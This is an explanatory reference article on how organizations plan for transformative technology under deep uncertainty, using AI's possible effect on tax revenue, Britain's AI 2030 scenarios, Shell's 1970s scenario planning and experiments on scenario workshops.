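# How organizations plan credibly for transformative technology that has not arrived

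## What makes a plan for a technology that does not exist yet credible?

A transformative technology is one that would change the economy, security or politics as deeply as industrialization did. Planners have to decide now what to do about it, without knowing whether or when it will arrive or what form it will take, and they have to guess at much of the world in which the plan would operate. Such a plan is credible if others have good reason to expect that, when the conditions it covers arise, the planners will carry it out and it will work.

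### A finance ministry's problem

At the end of 2026, officials in a finance ministry, for example, must decide what to prepare in case artificial intelligence (AI) becomes able to do most office work. AI has already transformed software development, according to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five possible futures for testing policy. How far and how fast it will spread through other office work is uncertain, and the answer directly affects tax. In October 2026 the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Kristalina Georgieva, warned that AI could shift economies away from labour and toward capital, as reported in The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026).

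In its July report on long-term risks, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR, 2026), the independent body that forecasts Britain's public finances, compared two futures with the same total output. In one, wages and salaries stay at 40 per cent of GDP and tax stays near 38 per cent. In the other, wages and salaries fall to 20 per cent of GDP by 2075-76 and profits rise to fill the gap. The average effective tax rate is 46 per cent on wages and 27 per cent on profits, so moving 20 per cent of GDP from wages to profits would cost the Treasury 3.8 per cent of GDP in tax. At the present size of the economy, that is roughly £115 billion a year, slightly more than the £109 billion Britain spent on debt interest in 2025-26 (OBR, *Economic and fiscal outlook*, 2026).

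The OBR describes its low-wage case as highly stylised and places it at the upper end of what economists have explored. But the case is mild in one respect, because the shift takes 45 years. The same shift within a five-year parliament would cut revenue by about three-quarters of a percentage point of GDP every year.

The United States also depends on taxing wages. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, attribute 84 per cent of federal revenue in 2024 to individual income and payroll taxes. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, puts labour taxes at two-thirds of revenue, probably a lower figure because individual income tax also falls on dividends and capital gains. Even if officials knew that AI would replace office workers, they would need to know who would profit from it before they could decide which tax law to draft. If a few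 firms own the AI and charge monopoly prices, Price and Suresh find, most of the lost wages become profit, which a government can tax, though corporate rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. If AI is cheap and open to everyone, prices fall and there is much less profit to tax.

### Forecasts, scenarios and triggers

Ministries usually start from a forecast of what will happen by a given date, or how likely it is, and then choose the policy that best fits it. For instance, the OBR forecasts that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to British productivity growth by the medium term, but calls the scale and timing highly uncertain. In *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)*, Lempert and Miro call planning from a forecast "predict-then-act" and note that it works well when uncertainties are small.

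It can also cope with risk, meaning uncertainty to which planners can attach sound probabilities. Suppose that a standby scheme costs £1 billion and would avert a loss of £20 billion. On average, it is worth having if the chance of the loss is above one in twenty. Under deep uncertainty, the people deciding do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes. For the same scheme, one adviser might put the chance at one in fifty and another at one in two, while a third expects a loss that the scheme would not cover. More data may not settle the argument. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* extends the definition to disagreement about how the system works and how to value the results. AI meets most of these conditions, and published forecasts for the arrival of human-level systems range from the next few years to the middle of the century and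 beyond.

Much ordinary planning assumes that past trends will continue. Labour's share of British income has held at around 55 per cent of GDP since the mid-1980s, even as computers spread, and the Office for Budget Responsibility's baseline assumes the share will stay roughly the same. A discontinuity is a change so abrupt that planning this way gives the wrong answer.

For such cases, planners use scenarios. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, used to test plans rather than to predict. The Government Office for Science attached no probabilities to its five scenarios. In the one named "Transformation Economy", AI replaces people in most tasks, displacement is widespread and most of the profits go overseas. This scenario describes post-transition conditions, the economic, political and security situation after a transformative technology has come into wide use. A finance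 ministry has to consider these conditions separately from the initial shock, because borrowing may get a country through two bad years but does not restore a lost tax base.

A contingency plan is a set of actions prepared for use only if a stated event occurs. *What's Plan B?* (Freedman, 2026) points out that Alan Milburn's recent report on youth unemployment in Britain lacks one. Milburn assumes a labour market with plenty of jobs and acknowledges that AI could have a large effect, but offers no alternative if it does.

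A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a planned action or a review of the contingency plan. Choosing one is difficult because the "arrival" of a technology can mean several things. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it, from its use in ordinary products and workplaces, and both of these from measurable effects on jobs, productivity or security. Officials worried about AI that can help design pathogens need to respond as soon as the capability exists. A finance ministry can wait for effects in the labour market before it pays out support, but it needs to start building the programmes earlier. Sarma and colleagues stress that better unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and benefits that follow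 workers between jobs all take years of legislation and administration.

### Two ways to fail, and two errors of timing

Officials can write a plan and ministers can approve it even though the people who would have to carry it out lack the money, the powers or the intention to do so. The sociologist Lee Clarke studied such plans. They can do harm, because anyone who believes in them has less reason to look for something better.

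A plan can also help cause what it prepares for. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent and may speed up development, so a forecast can become partly self-fulfilling. Similarly, if a finance ministry announces that it expects AI to replace most clerks by 2030 and will pay to retrain them, employers gain an official reason to stop hiring clerks. A defence ministry that prepares for a rival's breakthrough may persuade the rival to hurry.

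Guarding against one of these failures can make the other more likely. If a government publishes a detailed plan and funds it, the plan will be harder to abandon and easier for outsiders to check. Investors, employers and rival states will also take it more seriously.

Planners may also prepare too late, or prepare for something that never comes. For AI, Sarma and colleagues list several harms of preparing late, including dangerous capabilities in use without safeguards, regulatory chaos and falling behind countries with more coherent strategies. Needless preparation takes money from present problems, and premature rules can burden small firms more than large ones and discourage research. These harms are easier to overlook, since nobody can count the inventions that a rule prevented. Sarma and colleagues add that an appeal to catastrophe, taken far enough, can justify almost any level of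 precautionary spending. A finance ministry may well be biased toward preparing too little, because preparation comes out of this year's budget while the cost of not preparing falls on a successor.

One of the main findings of the OBR's July report, *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), is that early action costs much less than late action. But that finding concerns pressures such as ageing and health costs, which are far more predictable than AI, so it does not apply directly to a technology that may disappoint. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with preparations that would be useful whichever date proves right, including technical expertise in government and the capacity to evaluate AI systems. This is sensible, but it does not help with measures that are worthwhile only if the technology arrives soon, which include some of the most expensive ones.

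### Why results cannot settle the matter in advance

The OBR can show readers how far to trust its ordinary forecasts because it has made many of them. Since 2010 the median gap between its forecasts three years ahead and the outcome has been £34 billion. It uses past errors to draw fan charts, which show bands of probability around a central forecast, and on that basis gives a one-in-five chance that inflation in 2027 will exceed 4½ per cent. The OBR acknowledges that this method assumes future errors will resemble past ones.

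Nobody can yet score forecasters on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it is a one-time event that has not happened. AGI is usually taken to mean AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Skill at forecasting related questions is not a safe substitute for a track record on AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues note that a forecaster may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will reach a given test score by next year and still be poor at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance, for example, happen about 70 per cent of the time.

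Organizations planning for a technology that does not exist yet cannot learn from repeated trials. A fire service attends many fires, so it can change a procedure and see whether losses fall. A plan for AI that replaces office work will be used once at most, and its effect will be hard to judge even afterwards. If the tax base holds up, the plan may have saved it, or the danger may have been smaller than the planners feared. Before the event, outsiders can judge only the reasoning behind the plan and the arrangements for carrying it out.

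### Six tests

The following tests, which are this reference's own framework, apply to those two things. The evidence in later sections may show that some tests matter much more than others.

1. The planners have stated their assumptions. The OBR printed the two tax rates behind its AI scenario and said that it was holding them constant.
2. They have tied actions to observable triggers. A ministry might undertake, for example, to reopen its tax plans if wages and salaries stay below 37 per cent of GDP for a full year.
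3. Someone has assigned the money and the legal authority. A minister can start a wage-support scheme at once under an existing law with a budget behind it, but not under a bill that parliament has yet to debate.
4. The people responsible have rehearsed the plan. In late 2025 the IMF ran a closed simulation of AI's effect on public finances with about 50 experts, according to InternetUA's *МВФ назвав несподівану загрозу штучного інтелекту для економіки* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report in Ukrainian.
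5. Outsiders can check it. The British Treasury has to respond to the OBR's reports on fiscal risk, and it answered the July 2025 edition that November.
6. Those who must act will still want to when the trigger is reached. British policy assumes that fuel duty rises with inflation every year, and the OBR records that governments have postponed the increase 15 years in a row.

Unstated assumptions are perhaps the easiest fault to find in a plan. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues argue in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that governments' AI strategies assume, without saying so, that higher productivity will bring in more tax revenue. The OBR's arithmetic shows how that assumption could fail. If income moves from wages to profits and output does not change, revenue falls, so growth would have to make up the difference.

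Rehearsal is easy to overrate. The participants in the IMF's simulation estimated the damage and discussed possible remedies, including taxes on wealth, consumption and computing power. This was useful practice in thinking about the problem, but it fell well short of a tabletop exercise, in which the people responsible talk through their own decisions in an invented crisis. They might discover, for example, that the tax authority would need two years to collect a new tax.

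Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing a plan, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. But they caution against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations, and tests designed to last for years have become too easy for them, yet no single milestone like these dramatically changed policy. When a threshold is crossed, people dispute what it means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. A trigger that only starts a review avoids much of this difficulty, but it also lets a reluctant government hold the review and then do nothing.

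The sixth test is the hardest to apply because it concerns what people will want later. In early December 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the salience of AI had changed unbelievably in his four months in office, and that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet. Freedman, who quotes the remarks, takes them as a sign that the government is only now confronting the scale of the risk. They also show how fast political will can change. A contingency plan may not be triggered for ten years, and the ministers who would then have to act on it may not yet be in politics.

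## How does scenario planning work, and what did it do for Shell?

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a change whose timing nobody can predict, and its reputation rests largely on its use at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Shell's planners had been warning of a supply crisis since 1971. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut supplies in response to American and British support for Israel in the Yom Kippur war, and oil prices roughly quadrupled. Management writers have praised the planners' foresight ever since. Historians who have read Shell's papers and the British government's files agree that the planners gave these warnings but are less complimentary about what the warnings were for and how much they achieved.

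### From nuclear war to oil

At the RAND Corporation, the physicist Herman Kahn studied nuclear war, a subject with almost no past cases to extrapolate from. He left in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute to sell RAND's methods to companies. Shell was an early client, according to *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022), a history based on Shell's papers and British government records.

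Two Shell employees, Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, took up Kahn's approach. Newland, a former air force pilot, had overseen the company's operations in Nigeria, and Wack was an economist at its French subsidiary. In 1967 they joined a Hudson exercise that looked ahead to the year 2000. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) describes the two future worlds it produced. In the harmonious one, free trade continued and multinational companies dominated world commerce by the end of the century. In the "world of internal contradictions", governments took control of energy, and the big oil companies declined as the big coal companies had before them.

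In 1965, Shell introduced a planning system called the Unified Planning Machinery. It covered six years, the first in detail and the other five in outline. Wack recalls in *Scenarios* (1985) that managers had unconsciously designed it for a world of "more of the same". Shell began experimenting with scenarios in 1971 but kept using the old system alongside them until 1973.

### The method, step by step

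A planning team starts from a decision, because the decision determines how far ahead to look. A new oil facility typically took five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off, so managers considering a refinery needed to think about the oil market well beyond six years ahead.

Next the team lists the forces that could change the outcome. The Dutch public health and environment institute, RIVM, advises planners to map how the main variables affect one another and then scan for trends with a checklist such as DESTEP (demographic, economic, social, technological, ecological and political). The team then ranks these forces by importance and uncertainty. It includes the important, fairly certain forces in every scenario and can use the important, uncertain ones to distinguish the scenarios from one another.

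Wack thought it fundamental to separate the certain from the uncertain. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, he wrote, people can predict that the water will reach the foothills of the Himalayas within two days and the cities of the plain soon afterwards. He called such consequences "predetermined elements" and looked for them in each oil-producing country. At the production rates everyone projected, Iran's reserves would last for fewer and fewer years, so its government would gain by pumping less and charging more, whatever it thought of the West. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend. Wack concluded that no country had both ample reserves and a strong motive to extract them quickly, so the output the industry forecast was very unlikely.

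Planners use the forces that remain uncertain as the axes of a grid. In Wack's first attempt, in France, natural gas would be either plentiful or scarce, and the government would either open up its oil market or keep favouring French companies, which gave four scenarios. A grid like this is quick to explain and guarantees contrasting scenarios, but Wack found that it hardly helped anyone decide, because each scenario suggested an obvious strategy and the strategies conflicted.

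The planners then write a narrative for each scenario, showing how the world gets there from today and why each government or company would act as described. Writing the narrative exposes contradictions that are hard to see in a grid. Wack also insisted on including a "surprise-free" scenario. He thought such futures rarely came about, but he wanted one because managers tend to reject a set of scenarios that omits their own view of the world.

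Once the narratives are finished, managers test their existing plans against each one and note where the plans fail. They want a robust plan, which does acceptably well across many futures even if it is the best in none. Finally, they choose early signs to watch for, which are observations they would expect in one scenario but not in another. A sign can trigger action only if somebody has decided beforehand how to respond to it. One such sign appeared in February 1972, when the Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, said that his country might do better to leave oil in the ground than to put the proceeds in the bank.

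### How Britain built its AI scenarios

The British government's scenarios for AI in 2030 show the choices involved in building scenarios today. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) built the first set quickly in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts, to inform that November's AI Safety Summit. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the procedure.

The team began with 27 uncertainties, which allow more than 134 million combinations even with only two outcomes each. The team grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. It defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations.

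The next step was to check whether each extreme could plausibly occur with each extreme on the other axes, 40 pairs in all. Each implausible pair ruled out the eight combinations that contained it. These checks left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. The authors waited until after the vote to put back the detail and score each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

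| Score in the 2023 set | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How capable AI is | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| How open access is | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| How safe AI is | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| How widely people use it | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| How well countries cooperate | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

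Grouping the uncertainties made the exercise manageable, but it tied together factors that can change independently. The 2023 team treated AI's effect on jobs as part of how widely people use it, which made it hard to describe a country where everyone uses AI and few people lose their jobs. GO-Science called the two-outcome axes "unrealistically binary" but defended them as a way to reach a workable number of scenarios.

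The vote produced a varied set of scenarios, but the set leaves out some possibilities. In all five scenarios, AI that is open to everyone is unsafe and AI that a few companies control is fairly safe, so an official could not use them to see how a policy would fare if AI were both tightly held and dangerous. International cooperation also never scores above 3, partly because largely benign futures were deliberately left out.

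Software can search far more combinations than a workshop can. Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes a model of interacting global crises with 11 factors, which have 45 possible states between them and combine into 4.05 million scenarios for 2040. Analysts judged how strongly each state encourages or discourages the others, and a program added up these influences to find the few combinations that could persist. This avoids settling on two extremes too early. But the scores are still opinions, and few readers could check a whole matrix of them, whereas a minister can follow and question an argument about five axes.

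In its June 2026 update, the Government Office for Science added labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty and replaced the pairs of extremes with five-point scales, which together allow 15,625 combinations. The team says it otherwise kept to the 2023 method. It rewrote the scenarios with new evidence, merged two of the old ones and added a more hopeful one, "Augmented Growth", in which AI mostly assists workers. The most extreme scenario, "Take-Off", fills the gap in the first set. In it, a few American companies working with their government control the leading AI, which is unsafe.

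The scores are rough judgements. In "Slow Burn", the scenario with the slowest progress, access to AI scores 3 in the narrative but 2 in the annex that explains the changes. The authors also acknowledge that the new scenarios largely miss one possible future. They generally assumed that more capable AI would be more widely used, but law, cost or public distrust could keep very capable AI out of most workplaces.

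Giving no probabilities prevents officials from picking the likeliest scenario and ignoring the rest, and the authors do not have to defend numbers that nobody could justify. But a finance ministry with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on preparing for Take-Off and how much on Slow Burn. Without published probabilities, officials will supply their own, probably without writing them down.

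The scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing new in response to AI. This lets a department add its own policy to each scenario and see what changes, without the risk of counting it twice. But the assumption is unrealistic, as GO-Science conceded in the first set. Large anti-AI protests take place in some of the 2026 scenarios, and in "Transformation Economy" AI is the decisive political issue, yet no British government changes course. The scenarios are therefore more useful for testing a single policy than for judging how voters, opposition parties and other departments would react to it.

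### What Shell's planners foresaw

Michael Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and worked on its scenario team. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022), he writes that the planners, in a January 1971 paper, could not imagine oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975 or $3.50 by 1985.

Later that year the team presented a first set of scenarios. Wack lists four, though Turnbull counts three. In one, past trends continued. In another, producer governments tripled their tax on each barrel. In a third, the economy grew at half the expected rate, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. The set covered a wide range and was internally consistent, but senior managers could not use it. They were used to staking $5 million or $50 million on a well that might be dry, but they could use geology to judge that risk. The scenarios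 gave them no comparable basis for judgement.

The second set of scenarios, in September 1972, was more of an argument. In one group of three, oil supply ran short around 1975, when the oil companies' price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. Private companies solved the problem in one scenario, governments solved it in another, and in the third nobody did and an energy crisis followed. The other group described what it would take to avoid a shortage. In the most useful of these, the "three miracles" scenario, oil companies would have to find enormous reserves in every region at once, producing countries would have to pump at whatever rate consumers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity.

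Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30 per cent in each region. If the regions were independent, the chance of succeeding in just three of them would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. Managers who had thought of steady expansion as the safe assumption could now see that it depended on several unlikely discoveries.

Wack writes that by 1973 the team was certain the break would come and unsure only of when and how large it would be. The team also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the break came five or fifteen years late. It used them to measure Shell's regret, meaning how much worse off the company would be in each future than if it had chosen the best plan for that future.

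This chronology is doubtful. Jefferson says that the planners introduced "the Rapids" in an October 1974 report, a year after the embargo, and that a colleague, Gareth Price, coined the term. Andersson dates the start of work on the Rapids scenarios to 1971. Turnbull writes that Wack presented the future as a branching river in September 1972, but the drawing he reproduces comes from the October 1974 report. The planners certainly expected a break in the market before it happened, but their best-known image of it may date from afterward.

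The oil prices in Shell's scenarios were also too low. The highest price in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15 a barrel, in the "Energy Crisis" scenario. Jefferson says that before he joined Shell he had told David Barran, the chairman of its British parent company, to expect $10 to $12, and that he proved to be right. He was writing about fifty years later, so he may remember his forecast as better than it was. But if he is right, the highest price in Shell's scenarios was little more than half the actual price.

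In May 1973 the team issued a 38-page paper, the "Pink Book". It presented a single scenario, in which the prosperity of the industrial countries was under threat. The Pink Book called this an extreme assumption but urged governments to act on it. Shell's planners were most persuasive in this paper and in Wack's talk of rapids, where they had largely stopped offering a range of futures and instead made a forecast with the date left open. The British AI scenarios, which have no probabilities attached, are closer to Shell's first set, which its managers found useless.

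### What managers changed

After the presentation of September 1972, Shell's top managers decided to use scenarios in the central offices and the larger operating companies, and to warn the governments of oil-consuming countries informally. The main refining and marketing companies had to test their strategies against two of the shortage scenarios. Wack thought he had won over many of the managers at the next level down, but within months he found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios.

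He blamed the design, arguing that a document will not change managers' decisions unless it changes their picture of how the world works. So he gave each part of the business its own message. He told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refiners that their industry was about to become a low-growth one. His explanation leaves out incentives. In early 1973 the world economy was growing faster than at any time since the Korean War, and a manager who cancelled a refinery would certainly have lost business to protect against a shock that might not arrive for years.

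Scenario planning's clearest effect on Shell's investments before the oil shock was a costly mistake. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a new design of nuclear reactor. Jefferson traces the purchase to the planners' view that expensive oil would favour coal and nuclear power, and quotes Jimmy Davidson, the head of the planning department, saying that their work "resulted directly" in such investments. The partners could not build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought Shell out in 1981. The planners had been right that oil would become expensive, but they could not tell from this which alternative would be profitable.

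Other changes had mixed causes. Shell gave its national companies more freedom, reasoning that the shock would affect each country differently, but it was already less centralised than its rivals. It had begun to diversify in 1967, after Newland's first warnings and before Wack's scenarios. Turnbull says diversification helped to pay for the geophysical work behind the discovery of the Brent oil field in the North Sea in 1971. If so, the early study of the year 2000 may have earned Shell more than Wack's famous scenarios did.

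Wack writes that if any managers were still unconvinced, "the events of October soon made them believers". From then on, the scenarios gave managers in many countries a common way of describing what had happened to them. Wack says his simulations prepared Shell for a far more serious economic decline than it would otherwise have expected, but the preparation was incomplete. Jefferson, who arrived three months after the embargo began, found the company's estimates of growth and inflation too optimistic and says the recession hit harder than its operating companies had anticipated. He also says that in the mid-1970s Shell's chemicals planners mistook a rise in orders for a recovery and were considering a major expansion. With help from the medium-term scenarios, he convinced them that customers were only restocking.

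### Scenarios as persuasion

Shell also took its scenarios to governments. In the autumn of 1971 Barran warned the British prime minister, Edward Heath, of a world energy crisis in ten to twenty-five years. So did Victor Rothschild, who had recently retired as Shell's research director and now ran the Central Policy Review Staff, Heath's in-house think tank. But the Department of Trade and Industry expected oil prices to fall. When Rothschild wrote a briefing that November, Heath shelved it, worried that it would confuse ministers.

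Turnbull argues that Shell's warning was also meant to serve the company's own interests. Its executives feared that frightened governments would take control of the oil trade. They preferred governments to save energy and develop other fuels, which would weaken OPEC, the producers' cartel, and leave the oil companies in private hands. Andersson similarly reads the scenarios as tools for convincing managers, governments and the public that multinational oil companies had a lasting role.

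The archives show that the ideas travelled partly through former and seconded Shell employees on Rothschild's staff, one of whom, Ian Read, wrote its study of energy conservation. In May 1973 the staff completed an energy report with three scenarios, in which the price rose from $2.20 a barrel to $3.75 ("Easy"), $6 ("Scarce") or $9 ("Crisis"). Turnbull says that these resembled the prices Barran had mentioned to Heath in 1971. If so, Shell's chairman had given the prime minister a higher figure than his planners published in January 1973. The source may have been private conversations such as those with Jefferson.

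There is much less evidence that Shell changed what the government did before the embargo. Rothschild's staff recommended that Britain stop closing coal mines and adapt power stations to burn either coal or oil, but the Department of Trade and Industry still disagreed, and five months was too short to carry out either measure. Read's interest in conservation also came partly from American research, which Rothschild had come across on a visit in February 1973. Davidson presented Shell's remedies in Whitehall on 6 December, after the crisis had begun, and recalled that the head of the civil service slept through most of the talk. In January 1974 fuel shortages and a miners' dispute put Britain on a three-day working week.

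Shell's warning was sound even though Shell stood to gain from the response it recommended. A government that receives a scenario from a company with a stake in the response therefore has reason to judge the description of the danger separately from the proposed remedy. The issue is still current, since staff of Google DeepMind and IBM were among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed Britain's 2026 AI scenarios, alongside academics and non-profit researchers.

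### How much the scenarios explain

The case that scenario planning greatly improved Shell's performance is weak. Foresight alone cannot explain how Shell performed, because other oil companies had it too. BP foresaw in a 1967 study that OPEC might restrict supply, and it also warned the British government. Other oil companies warned governments elsewhere.

The timing is another difficulty. If a refinery took five years to bring into service, Shell had decided to build most of those it was operating in 1973 before Wack reached London. A warning in September 1972 came too late to change those decisions, though it could still stop new projects. Most of any advantage must therefore have come from reacting faster once the shock arrived, by cancelling tankers and refineries while competitors were still waiting for demand to return. This is plausible, and the Harvard Business Review's introduction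 to Wack's article gives a similar example from 1981, when Shell sold its surplus stocks before a glut brought prices down, while other companies were still hoarding. The introduction does not show that scenarios prompted the sale.

Shell's profits are also weak evidence that scenario planning helped, because higher oil prices sharply raised profits at all the big oil companies after 1973. Shell's orders for tankers and refineries would be better evidence if they fell earlier or further than BP's and Exxon's between 1972 and 1976, but Wack doesn't give those figures.

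Much of the method's fame came later, through Wack's articles and the consultants who followed him. Turnbull cites the historian Bretton Fosbrook, who thinks the story belongs more to business schools than to business history. Turnbull agrees with much of this, but he finds in Wack's papers that the forecasts did influence the company. On this evidence, the scenarios probably shortened Shell's reaction to the oil shock by some months, and they also helped lead it into a costly nuclear venture. They probably contributed little to the company's later success.

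## Does scenario planning improve decisions or results?

Shell's use of scenarios became famous because oil prices rose. If large discoveries had kept oil cheap, the same scenarios would have looked like an expensive distraction, even though their reasoning would have been no worse. Because the outcome of a decision depends partly on luck, one company's results are poor evidence about its planning method.

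A list of successes is also weak evidence that scenario planning improves results. By 1981, 38 per cent of Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in the United States, reported using scenarios (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*). With so many users, a few would have had a striking success by luck, and people remember those cases. Companies that used scenarios and then did badly have little reason to publicise it.

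Comparing companies that use scenario planning with those that don't is also misleading. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), who reviewed 137 articles for *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, point out that the method takes a lot of money and staff time, so financially solid companies are more likely to use it. Users would therefore tend to be more profitable than non-users even if scenarios had no effect on profits. Because of these obstacles, several researchers have tested the more modest claim that scenarios change people's judgement.

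### Experiments with students

Planners hope that scenarios will reduce overconfidence. When people give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the right answer, the range is usually too narrow. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker had MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margin or market share for a business issue of their own choosing. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. The study had no control group, so some of the widening may have come from thinking about the question again. Wider ranges are an improvement only if they contain the true value more often.

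Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996) did have a comparison group, and its result was less encouraging. They gave 186 psychology undergraduates one scenario, two or none, then asked them to forecast quantities such as world population or Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Two conflicting scenarios raised confidence as much as one did, although planners write several scenarios partly to stop people trusting any single forecast.

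The two experiments may conflict less than they seem. Kuhn and Sniezek treated confidence and subjective uncertainty as separate, and the number and type of scenarios did affect the students' uncertainty. Someone who has just read about a subject may feel better informed and still admit that the answer could lie in a wide range.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found that scenario planning reduced framing bias among 252 graduate management students. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains instead of losses. Scenario planning also improved the quality of the students' decisions more than traditional strategy tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated that quality themselves.

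An experiment on fishery management comes closer to testing actual choices. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked participants to recommend a strategy using software that presented the future either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases. Whether their choices were better depends on how likely those cases are, since a manager who guards against an improbable collapse may give up part of the catch every year.

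Scenarios can also distort judgement. In two experiments described in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people judged one scenario differently once they had seen its opposite, even though demand for a product in a recession, for example, does not depend on whether the forecaster has also imagined a boom. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates saw a biased account of the business environment before developing scenarios. The account could dramatically change their scenarios, so whoever writes the briefing for a workshop has considerable influence over the scenarios it produces.

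### Transport experts and 30-year investments

Undergraduates forecasting Chicago's murder rate have nothing at stake and few settled opinions to revise. Phadnis and colleagues ran workshops with people who knew the subject, at three American transport agencies that were considering investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The participants included heads of freight carriers, transport executives from large firms and government planners. The agencies had chosen them for their knowledge of the region and told them their advice would inform the plan.

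A few days before the workshop, each expert filled in a questionnaire. In the first two studies, it asked whether the agency should make each investment and how confident the expert was in that advice. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, with a similar mix of carriers, shippers and planners in each group. At the workshop, each group watched a video about its scenario, discussed what freight transport would need in that world and judged the investments. Each expert used poker chips on a voting sheet to divide 100 points among the useful investments and cast up to three vetoes against wasteful ones.

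The experts answered the questionnaire again and then saw the other groups' scenarios and votes. Together they discussed which investments were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none. Then they answered the questionnaire a third time.

In Study I, at a state transport department, the researchers could compare 343 judgements that experts made before the workshop with those the same experts made at the end. The experts had changed 189 of them (55 per cent), by reversing their advice, altering their confidence or both. But the overall distribution of confidence hardly changed. Experts were "highly certain" of 158 judgements before and 157 after, and the shifts at the lower levels were small enough to be due to chance. Study II, at an ocean port, measured confidence on a finer scale. The experts changed 198 of 285 judgements (69 per cent), but their average confidence stayed at 0.81, where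 1 is certainty and 0.5 is even odds.

Confidence rose in about as many judgements as it fell. This matches neither Schoemaker's result nor Kuhn and Sniezek's, and it led Phadnis and colleagues to doubt that using several scenarios corrects experts' overconfidence.

The content of the scenario mattered more. By lunchtime in Study II, when each expert had worked with only one scenario, the experts had changed 288 of 404 judgements. Where a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 39 of the 62 changes (63 per cent) favoured the investment, and where it had found the investment wasteful, 48 of 70 (69 per cent) went against it. Experts were assigned to scenarios at random, so their advice about a railway depended partly on chance. An organization that shows its managers a single vivid future can expect their judgements to shift towards investments that suit that future. The comparison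 is slightly circular, though, because the experts' votes helped to decide which investments counted as useful.

Experts were least likely to change judgements they had been completely certain about. In Study II they changed 37 per cent of these, compared with 71 per cent overall, and the pattern in Study I was similar. Part of the difference may arise because someone already at the top of the scale cannot become more confident. Even so, a workshop meant to unsettle an organization's most confident managers will probably affect them least.

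Study III, at a federal agency, is the most relevant to a technology that may never arrive. In it, 27 experts judged how the agency should invest in 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ports. They chose one of four options for each type, which gave 351 recommendations.

| Option | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible): carry out specific projects | 229 (65%) | 176 (50%) |
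| 2 | 53 (15%) | 54 (15%) |
| 3 | 43 (12%) | 81 (23%) |
| 4 (most flexible): allocate funds to that type of infrastructure | 26 (7%) | 40 (11%) |

Support for the least flexible option fell by 15 percentage points, though it remained the most common choice. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that American infrastructure was in such poor condition that some experts wanted specific projects immediately, regardless of how the future turned out.

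None of the three studies had a control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited. People often change some of their answers when they answer the same questions twice within a week, so some of the changes in Studies I and II would have happened without scenarios. Random changes are a less likely explanation for Study III, where the answers moved in one direction. But the experts had read in the questionnaire which options were more flexible, and after a day discussing how much depends on the future, they may have given the answers they thought were expected. The statistical test also treated the recommendations as independent, although each expert made 13, so it overstates how certain the result is.

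Flexibility also has drawbacks that the experts did not have to face. Money that an agency has set aside for ports in general does not help them handle more freight until it is spent, and a later minister can divert it more easily than money under contract to a builder.

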